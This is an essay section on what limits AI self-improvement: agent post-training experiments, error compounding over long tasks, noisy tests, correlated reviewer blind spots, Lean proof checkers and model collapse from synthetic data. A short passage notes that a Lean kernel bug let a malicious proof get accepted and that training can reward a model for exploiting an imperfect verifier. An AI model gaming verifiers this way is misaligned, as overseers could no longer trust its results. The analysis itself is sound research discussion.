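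*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on broader research than Lambert had in mind. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 had to post-train a small base model, Qwen3-4B, to do better at six kinds of task at once. They had public data and eight chips each, but no research advice from people and no stronger model to consult. After 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000, the model's average score had risen from 15.9 to 67.3. The version that Qwen's developer had trained to follow instructions scored 66.5. On a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about, the agents' model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9.

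This is good evidence that agents can already improve several abilities together, and that the gains carry over to new tests. But the agents' model was worse at mathematics and logic than the developer's version, and without its lead in multi-step tasks it would have scored 61.6 on the first set of tests, against 63.4. Much of the public data also came from stronger models, and the developer's best reasoning model of the same size scored 80.5.

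The experiment supports Lambert on repetition. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same collection of reasoning examples as their main source of training data. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available. They twice tried building on different data but dropped both attempts because the scores were lower. Their best score reached about 60 on the first day, and the other three days added about seven points. But the agents gained from working together, since every new best model after hour 21 drew on the work of more than one agent.

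Better ways of organising agents can remove some of this friction. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents made smaller and smaller changes as the record of their past attempts grew. One agent reported reaching the practical limit when its program took 1,710 processor cycles. A team that periodically deleted its whole history and restarted from its best solution later got down to 1,077 cycles on the same task.

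To isolate the effect, Tan and colleagues took a team that had stalled on a programming contest problem and continued its work with and without a restart. The team improved by 1.4% with its history intact and by 9.2% after a restart, which cost about 60% as much. Across four tasks, teams that restarted beat agents working separately on the same budget by an average of 10%. Each restart tended to bring a smaller gain than the one before, which Tan and colleagues attribute to solutions getting close to the best possible.

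Dividing up the work helps too. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that had specialised roles and shared their experience wrote low-level chip programs that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents that worked independently. AI teams are now much less varied than human ones, but Trammell thinks they could eventually become more varied, because developers can reshape a neural network far more easily than a brain.

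None of these studies measured how much of a gain reached a successor that then did better research, so they can't show whether the transmitted fraction is rising fast enough. In the example with a potential gain of 1.4, an increase from 60% to 72% would cross the threshold. But this improvement can happen only once, and the fraction can't exceed 100%, so if research keeps getting harder, the potential gain has to rise as well.

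The limits on how many agents people can use have already risen. In *Where I stand on RSI*, a September essay on recursive self-improvement, Lambert (2026) still calls his view moderate, but he describes frontier companies with thousands of agents working at once and "fairly productively". In March, he had doubted that most people could think of even 300 to 400 tasks a day. Three days after the essay, he said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, a podcast with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, that both of them were very uncertain about where AI was heading.

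Control over budgets is different because better models don't automatically get more chips. Research leaders may give AI more freedom as its results improve, and Burtsev points out that competition can change how much work companies delegate. But leaders can also refuse to give AI that freedom, so this is the only friction on Lambert's list that people could deliberately keep in place.

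## Mistakes in long tasks and noise in testing improvements

An AI agent has to complete a piece of research correctly before anyone can build on it, and a long task gives it many chances to go wrong. Suppose each step fails with probability ε, the failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

(1 − ε)^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At these rates, AI seems to have almost no chance of carrying out months of research unaided.

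But the same formula means that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the agent completes the 100-step task 90% of the time. The longest task it can complete half the time is about 0.69/ε steps, so cutting the error rate ε from 1% to 0.1% raises that length from 69 steps to 693. Halving the error rate doubles the length, however low the rate already was. If developers keep halving it at regular intervals, the length grows exponentially, which would explain the exponential growth in METR's time horizons.

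Short tests can make this progress hard to see. A rise from 99% to 99.5% per step looks tiny on a single-step test, but it doubles the length of task a model can feasibly complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge a long task required, so the models only had to carry it out. They argue that when simple tasks get longer, models fail because they make mistakes in execution, not because they can't reason.

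### Half-lives of AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to METR's first time horizons, which came from 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. Ord measured the length of a task in minutes of human work and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. This fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

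The half-life also shows how much shorter tasks have to be when people need reliable results. An agent with a time horizon of one hour could do 19-minute tasks with 80% reliability, 9-minute tasks with 90% and 52-second tasks with 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the tasks about ten times shorter. Halving the failure rate doubles all these lengths, so the 99% length reaches any given value about six doublings after the 50% length does. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in early 2025, that lag is roughly four years.

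An AI system that improves AI with little supervision may need the higher reliability, since nobody would be there to notice its failures. If a verifier can easily reject failed attempts, 50% reliability may be enough.

### When errors are not independent

The simple formula is too pessimistic when mistakes cluster. Imagine an agent that misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet it completes 99% of tasks, however long they are.

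It is also too pessimistic when an agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it can do tasks ten times as long. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR compared failed runs by older and newer models and found the newer ones much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. The newer models still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

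Sinha and colleagues found that a model becomes more likely to err once its own earlier errors are in the text it is working from, which makes long tasks harder. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it. The effect makes no difference when a single error ruins the task, but in a task that can survive a few errors, the first can lead to more.

We can't tell from a curve of success against task length which of these effects is strongest. METR found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, while a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. By February 2026 Ord had concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape.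 Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per minute and the other half 0.1%. On very short tasks the average is about 5% per minute. On hour-long tasks the agent already fails nearly all the hard ones, so making the tasks a minute longer reduces its remaining successes by only about 0.12%. The failure rate appears to have fallen about fortyfold, although it is constant within every task.

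Zhao gets more information from repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a similar two-hour task. If the rate rises as a task goes on, success at the two-hour task is less likely. The results pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older of METR's two public datasets, and for three of the five that Zhao could test in the same way in the newer one. But when Zhao looked separately at tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones in the newer data, no strong model showed a clear rise. No model in either dataset showed a clear fall.

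A rising rate could mean that mistakes compound, or that long tasks are harder for AI than we would expect from how long they take people. To find out which, researchers would have to test agents on versions of the same task that differ in length.

### Limits on reliability, and checking partway

Some errors may be impossible to train away. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

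R* = I(X;Y) ÷ H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before the model sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. A formal proof or a fully specified program has a ceiling of 1. A factual question may start lower, but a web search can raise its ceiling to 1. The ceiling for a poem stays below 1 because readers want different things. AI research includes all these kinds of work, from fully specified tasks like making a program run faster without changing its output to underspecified ones like making a model that users will like better.

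Majumdar also proves that the chance of an acceptable output falls at least exponentially as the output gets longer. The proof assumes that every step carries some minimum risk of a serious error, and that no later step can make up for one. An agent that runs its code, sees a failure and fixes the bug violates the second assumption. The result therefore applies better to text a model writes in one go than to an agent's work over several days.

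How far a mistake spreads depends on the task. In code, most lines depend mainly on nearby lines, so a mistake tends to stay local and a verifier can catch it early, but a bad line in a poem can spoil the whole poem. Majumdar shows that using a verifier to correct the work partway through slows the loss of reliability.

Long tasks are much less of an obstacle when agents can check their work as they go. If nobody can tell whether a 1,000-step task has gone wrong until the end, the agent that gets 99% of its steps right would need about 23 million steps, on average, to complete it once. If a perfect verifier checks each stretch of ten steps and has the agent redo the faulty ones, the average falls to about 1,106. Even a verifier that misses one faulty stretch in twenty would raise the chance of success on a single pass through the task from 0.004% to about 59%.

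### Choosing improvements with noisy tests

Developers also have to find out which changes help, and their measurements are noisy. Training runs vary by chance, and some benchmarks add their own noise. Majumdar proves that if a question has several good answers but the benchmark accepts only one, chosen at random, unchanged models' scores won't agree perfectly between two rounds of testing.

Suppose AI agents propose 100 changes to a training method. Their true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The developer tests each change once, with random error that has a standard deviation of 2%, and adopts the change with the highest score.

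The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The scores combine true effects and noise, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24%, and the winner appears to gain 5.6%. But true differences make up only a fifth of the variance in the scores, so on average only a fifth of that gain, about 1.1%, is real. With perfect tests, the developer would have gained 2.5%.

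In general, if s is the standard deviation of the true effects and v that of the noise,

expected true gain = 2.5 × s² ÷ √(s² + v²)

Averaging repeated tests reduces v in proportion to the square root of their number, so sixteen tests cut it from 2% to 0.5%.

| Tests of each change | Total tests | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's true gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.6% | 1.1% | 45% |
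| 4 | 400 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 71% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 89% |
| 64 | 6,400 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 97% |
| Perfect tests | n/a | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The last column is the part of Burtsev's transmitted fraction that depends on testing. If a loop has a gain of 1.4 without losses, and noisy tests are the only loss, testing each change once reduces the gain to 0.63. Testing each change sixteen times reduces it only to 1.25. In this example, noise increases the computing power needed for testing but doesn't block progress.

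A developer can also get more from the same number of tests by concentrating them on the most promising changes. If it tests all 100 changes once and then tests the best 20 another fifteen times each, it uses 400 tests and gains about 2.1%, compared with 1.8% if it spreads the 400 tests evenly. Having more ideas helps much less. If agents proposed 1,600 changes and the developer tested each one once, the top-scoring change would appear to gain 7.5% but would actually gain only 1.5%. Using the same 1,600 tests on 100 changes would yield 2.2%. So when AI makes ideas easy to produce, the chips needed to test them become more valuable.

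Smaller improvements take more tests to find. If true effects shrink tenfold and the noise stays the same, the developer needs a hundred times as many tests to recover the same share of the gain. This is one way research gets harder as a system matures. Large improvements are much easier to find, since a change worth 10% stands out from noise of 2% in a single test.

Noise can also make progress look faster than it is. If a developer adopted one winner per cycle after a single round of tests and added up the apparent gains, it would think its system had improved by 72% after ten cycles, when the true figure was about 12%. Testing each winner again on fresh data would reveal the difference with little extra work.

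Running more tests doesn't reduce a bias that all of them share. If a change helps small models but harms large ones, sixteen tests on small models will measure the benefit more precisely but still miss the harm to large ones.

### Redundancy and correlated mistakes

Engineers often protect a system by having several components do the same job. Suppose three reviewers, human or AI, each miss 10% of faulty changes. If their misses are independent, one faulty change in a thousand gets past all three on average.

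Reviewers who share a blind spot are much less useful. If 5% of faulty changes are of a kind that none of the three can recognise, slightly more than 5% get through, about fifty times as many as before. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would still let that 5% through. Strict reviewing also blocks good changes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good changes and any one of them can block a change, the three together reject 27% of them.

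Copies of one AI model are likely to share blind spots. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (cited by Zhao) found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Some of this is because tasks differ in difficulty. Whatever the cause, a model that has failed a task will probably fail it again, so asking it to retry or to check its own answer gives less protection than the simple calculation suggests.

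Redundancy therefore works best when the checks fail in different ways. A developer could combine models from different companies, programs that run the code, and people who know what the result should look like. For mathematics, the developer can use a proof checker.

### Proof checkers and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every logical step against basic axioms. The kernel works nothing like a language model, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

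On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation on average. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI*, a review of the release, that most attempts used a single prompt. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced roughly one family of results for every eleven problems. Such a low success rate is no great obstacle with a reliable verifier, because the failures can be discarded.

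But only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation.

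A single wrong sign thus invalidated three manuscripts, and an undetected error could spread through a chain of AI research in the same way. The first day's corrections affected about 2.4% of the collection, but that is a poor estimate of the true error rate, since nobody could have read all the manuscripts by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of them to be right or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about manuscripts without Lean proofs. Reports differ on who caught the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

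Lean confirms that a proof is valid, but people still have to make sure that it proves what they think it does. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, cited in Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, proposes checking whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November passed all four checks. The proof is about 17 million lines long, far too long for a person to check, but the statement it proves is a single line that mathematicians had already written for Lean's shared library.

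Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean code for OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not match the written paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found the mismatch. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result stands, but anyone who builds on the paper's argument is relying on something Lean did not check.

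A proof checker also can't show whether a result is useful. One of the manuscripts gave a method of multiplying matrices that needs far fewer operations when the matrices are large enough. Neural networks rely on matrix multiplication, but a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody had yet found a case where the method was faster in practice, so it may not be a major step towards self-improving AI. Developers still have to run noisy experiments to learn whether a change makes a real model cheaper or better.

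Even the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. Using several checkers therefore protects well against accidental mistakes but less well against someone looking for a way past all of them. Training can amount to such a search if it rewards a model for whatever an imperfect verifier accepts.

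## Training models on model-generated data

An imperfect verifier also affects what the next model learns, because developers train new models partly on text, code and reasoning that earlier models wrote. If those examples contain mistakes or leave out unusual cases, the successor may learn the same mistakes and gaps. The calculations of loss between cycles assumed that a successor keeps its predecessor's abilities and loses only part of the new gain. Model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety when models train repeatedly on earlier models' outputs, would break that assumption, and each model could then be worse than the one before.

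### Why copies of copies lose variety

Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve, and a model learns that curve from the heights of 100 people by calculating their average and their variance, which measures how spread out they are. The model then generates 100 new heights by drawing at random from the fitted curve. A second model fits a curve to the generated heights and generates 100 more for a third model, and so on, so only the first model is fitted to real measurements.

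A sample is usually a little less spread out around its own average than the population it came from. If every model takes the variance of its sample at face value, then with n samples per generation,

expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation, to 37% of the original after 100 generations. Half of all runs end below about 13%, but a few runs in which the variance happens to rise pull up the average.

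Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the underestimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variety still disappears in almost every run. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original, so the variance in a typical run still shrinks by about 1% a generation. The fitted average also wanders, since every model copies the last one's random error and adds its own. This noise accumulates into drift because nobody measures real people again.

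Larger samples slow the loss in proportion, so with a million heights per generation, the expected variance would fall by only a millionth each time. Rare cases are easier to lose. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives the chance that something with frequency p is missing from a batch of M samples as (1 − p)^M. In a batch of 1,000 programs, a technique used by one program in 100 is almost certain to appear, but a technique used by one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent. If it is absent, a model that gives no probability to things it has never seen can't bring it back. Riis compares this to how a small animal population loses rare genes by chance, even when nothing selects against them.

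### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with their *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. They trace the problem to three sources of error: finite samples, networks that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training methods.

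To test this on language, they took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.) They then gave the model each passage of 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and had it write the next 64. They trained the next model on these outputs, which formed a dataset as large as the original, and repeated the process for several generations.

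Later models still learned part of the task but predicted the real articles less well. They wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

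The experiment was a severe test. In the main version, each model was trained only on the previous model's output, and nothing removed bad passages. The text-generation method also favoured likely continuations, which reduces variety by itself. An AI company would have to discard all its human-written text and skip quality control to reproduce these conditions.

### Keeping the earlier data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers add synthetic data to their existing data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and they trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. The error on test stories rose from one generation to the next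 when models trained only on the new stories, but stayed level or fell when they trained on all of them.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore tried replacing all the old stories with an equally large collection of new ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the old data helped for some reason other than quantity.

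Their mathematical explanation uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, such as a house's price from its size and age. Each generation estimates the weights from labels that its predecessors produced. When new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error. When data accumulate, each generation's new labels are a smaller share of the data, and generation i adds at most about 1/i² as much error as the first. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total error stays below about 1.65 times the first generation's, however many generations follow.

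| Data for each generation | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, fixed amount | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| New data only, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 | No limit |
| All data so far | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 | At most 1.65 |

The errors in the table are multiples of the error after one generation. Accumulation works in this model even though the original data make up only 1% of the total by the hundredth generation.

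Accumulation gave weaker protection for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image models on photographs of faces. With replacement, the models eventually produced only one kind of face. With accumulation, they kept the main differences between faces, but error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. A similar loss of detail might matter in AI research, where solving a problem can depend on an unusual technique.

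### The dispute over mixing real and synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They showed that if synthetic data make up any fixed share of the training data, even 1%, a model's error eventually stops falling, no matter how much more data it gets. In the simplest version of their model, the error can't go below

floor = p² × mismatch

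where p is the synthetic share and the mismatch measures how far the synthetic labels differ from the real ones. Larger models suffered more when the mismatch was large, although the theory predicts that this can reverse once a model is very large relative to its data.

This is consistent with the accumulation result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors need not keep growing from generation to generation, while Dohmatob and colleagues found that more data cannot reduce the error to its minimum when part of the data is systematically wrong. The floor may also be so low that a developer never gets close enough to notice it. It is 25% of the mismatch when half the data are synthetic, 1% when the synthetic share is 10%, and 0.01% when the share is 1%.

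The order of training can remove the error floor. Li and Zou (2026) confirmed in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* that the floor remains when real and synthetic examples arrive in random order. But if a model trains on the synthetic data first and the real data second, the real data can correct what it learned earlier, and the error keeps falling as real data are added. This is only partly reassuring, because the use of synthetic data is best established in post-training, after a model has learned from human text.

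Large experiments show that synthetic text can help, at least for one generation. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster. Textbooks written from scratch by a model gave clearly worse results than ordinary pages when used alone, and a mixture of two-thirds textbooks also did worse. A rephrased page keeps most of the information that a person put into the original, which may be why it is safer than an invented textbook.

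Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some concern the error on real data, others the loss of variety or the appearance of invented material, and one the falling value of additional data. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. *Context Collapse* (2026) still reports at least eight definitions in use.

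Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom worked on the accumulation study, conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely under realistic conditions, because developers keep their real data and are getting better at filtering. In a simple model, the number of generations before all variety disappears is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. With the roughly quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing a total collapse begin. But Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases, and they can't say how many or how fast.

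Training on model-generated data can remove useful variety long before it reduces the data's overall spread. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of image models, each only on images generated by the previous one. The early models produced new images, but within several generations the models could only copy their training images. The generated images had gathered into many tight clusters, but the range they covered had hardly changed, so a calculation based on variance would have missed most of the loss. Starting with more images delayed the loss, and choosing a more varied subset of the generated images for each round of training slowed it.

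### What selection preserves

The loops described so far do not favour good outputs over bad ones. Riis studies loops that do, using simple models that predict the next word from the few words before it. In a demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, repeated unfiltered copying removed rare three-word sequences. The model then had to rely on shorter sequences, and its text became more generic. When a filter favoured words that let the text continue without reaching unfamiliar sequences, the model kept using longer sequences but repeated itself more.

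Riis proves that the long-run result depends on what the filter rewards. If text generators look several words ahead but people publish their output unfiltered, the published text eventually loses any structure that takes looking ahead to find, and looking ahead stops being useful. If publication rewards a standard that short-range prediction can't meet, such as correctness or novelty, the deeper structure survives. The proof covers only these simple models and gradual rules of selection, but it shows that synthetic data have no single long-run effect.

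A filter can also remove useful information. A model trained on finished proofs learns what a correct proof looks like, but not which approaches failed or how the writer noticed. Riis points out that a model learning to debug programs or search for proofs may need to see failed attempts. Training only on accepted results could therefore make a model better at imitating finished research without making it equally good at doing research.

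### Verifiers bring early gains and a limit

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a loop in which a model generates examples, an outside verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains on the accepted examples. The verifier, which may be a person or a better model, never explains its decisions, but each one gives the model some information about what the verifier knows.

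The analysis again uses linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the correct weights, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center, and accepts an example if the label is close enough to the estimate's prediction. The verifier's bias is the distance between this estimate and the correct weights.

In a single round, filtering removes many of the examples in which the first model's random errors are largest, which makes the next model more accurate. It also pulls the next model towards the verifier's estimate, which reduces accuracy if that estimate is wrong. Training on filtered data helps when the first effect is larger, so a slightly biased verifier can be very useful for a model trained on little real data.

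Over many rounds, the random errors fade but the bias remains. Yi and colleagues prove that, on average, each round shrinks the gap between the model and the verifier's estimate by at least a fixed proportion, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise disappears and the model converges to that estimate. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but doesn't change the estimate the model reaches.

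Suppose the correct value of a weight is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and each round removes 30% of the distance between the model and the verifier. Ignoring noise, the model's error depends at first on where it started:

| Model's first estimate | Error at the start | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
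| 10.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

The model that starts at 12 improves and then levels off. The model that starts at 9 improves until it is almost exactly at the true value of 10, then gets worse as it moves past 10 towards the verifier's value. The model that starts at 10.2 is already more accurate than the verifier, so every round makes it worse. With an unbiased verifier, all three would converge on 10.

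Yi and colleagues tested the theory in three settings, the first of which was a simulated regression with eight weights. One round of filtered training, with 100 real and 800 synthetic examples, improved the estimate when the verifier's bias was small and worsened it when the bias was large. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the model converged to the verifier's estimate instead of the true weights, and it converged faster when the verifier was stricter.

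In the second experiment, a generator of handwritten digit images started with only 500 real examples. The verifier was a separate network that had learned to tell real digits from generated ones and kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's output for each digit. Yi and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, on which lower scores are better. With a verifier that had seen 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off, and its best score after 40 rounds was 21.17. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. Without filtering, quality became much worse.

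With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, performance plateaued earlier or even declined. The strong verifier also rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate. It had been trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, and its decisions passed on some of what it had learned, so its success doesn't show that the generator created knowledge out of nothing.

In the third experiment, a small language model learned to summarise news articles. It first trained on an eighth of the available articles, then wrote summaries for all of them. Yi and colleagues kept the eighth of these summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for 15 rounds. The model's score rose for several rounds and then levelled off, but it stayed near its starting level when the summaries were not filtered. The verifier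 had access to the human answers, and the final test used the same measure of shared words. The experiment therefore supports the prediction of early gains followed by a plateau, but it provides little evidence about how a biased judge would affect the results.

Making a verifier stricter doesn't always help. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) extends the theory to a verifier that has access to the truth but accepts answers within a chosen margin of error. When training updates every weight, a tight enough margin shrinks the model's initial error by a constant factor each round. When training updates only some weights, as developers often do to save computation, a very tight margin can increase the error because too few examples pass. Some randomness in the generated answers also helps, since a model that always gives nearly the same answer gives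 the verifier little to choose from.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a single correct set of weights, which may not exist for language. Their verifier also never changes, whereas an AI company can update its verifiers with new experiments or better human judgements. Each update would change where the model settles. The plateau is therefore a limit on what a model can learn from one verifier, and further progress depends on how fast the verifiers improve.

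### Imitation has no direction

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply similar reasoning directly to the intelligence explosion. A language model learns by making its predictions match its training text as closely as possible. If a model with output distribution Q writes all the text for a successor with distribution R, the successor's average error is

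error = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the text, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from its predecessor. It is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible result of this training is an exact copy. With finite samples the successor will differ from its predecessor, but nothing in the training makes that difference an improvement. Good's argument depends on machines designing better machines, and a machine does not do this by writing endless training text for copies of itself.

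Outside data can supply the missing direction. Let P be the true distribution and αₜ the share of outside data in generation t:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Each generation multiplies the initial error by 1 − αₜ, where αₜ is the outside share in generation t. The outside share can shrink towards zero and the initial error will still vanish, as long as the shares add up to infinity. The revised version of the paper corrects the assumption that the share must stay above a fixed minimum.

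Suppose the outside share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these shares is infinite, and 1/(t + 1) of the initial error remains after t generations. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is only about 0.64, and more than half of the initial error remains after every generation.

| Outside share in successive generations | Initial error left after 9 generations | After 99 generations | Long run |
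|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

The calculation leaves out the sampling noise that shrank the bell curve. Zenil and colleagues show that this noise also becomes negligible if the number of outside examples in each generation keeps growing. A company could meet both conditions even as synthetic data came to make up almost all of its training set, if the set grew fast enough.

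Outside information can also enter by means other than a share of the data. AlphaGo Zero generated all its own games, but the rules of Go determined who had won. A proof checker can reject a model's proof, and a timer can show that a model's new program is slower than the old one. Zenil and colleagues accept that such systems can improve with almost no human-written material. They also point out that a loop without people can still get information from the world, because an autonomous system could run experiments and read instruments.

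A model can also sometimes improve without new data. Processing data can't add information about the outside world that the data didn't contain, but it can reveal consequences that nobody had worked out. For example, a large number fully determines its factors, but finding them may take years of computation. Mathematics and programming leave a lot of room for this kind of progress. A model can't find the boiling point of a new compound this way unless the existing evidence determines it.

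Zenil and colleagues claim in their subtitle that a singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". This claim is weaker than it sounds because the term covers building and testing explicit programs, equations or other models, even when a neural network does it. They say that frontier developers have already adopted such methods, including in Fable and Astra. Their argument rules out an explosion by pure imitation, but it doesn't show that a loop with outside tests must fail. Their more serious concern is that an intelligence explosion would move into areas where no good test exists yet, so the system would also have to improve its own evaluators.

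### Which tasks the critique applies to

AI companies rarely train a model on everything its predecessor wrote. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current methods, describes separate stages for generating data, selecting it, training on it and evaluating the result. Sheen and Zhou list three common ways to select data: comparing answers with known ones, running code, and asking another model to judge. In reinforcement learning, the reward serves as the selection method. In practice, therefore, poor selection is a greater danger than the use of model-generated data itself.

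The critique is weak for formal mathematics, games and program speed. In these areas the verifier measures its target with almost no bias, and it keeps working when the model becomes better than any person. Models may still lose variety if they train only on the most common kinds of solution, so developers have to keep unusual correct solutions in the training data.

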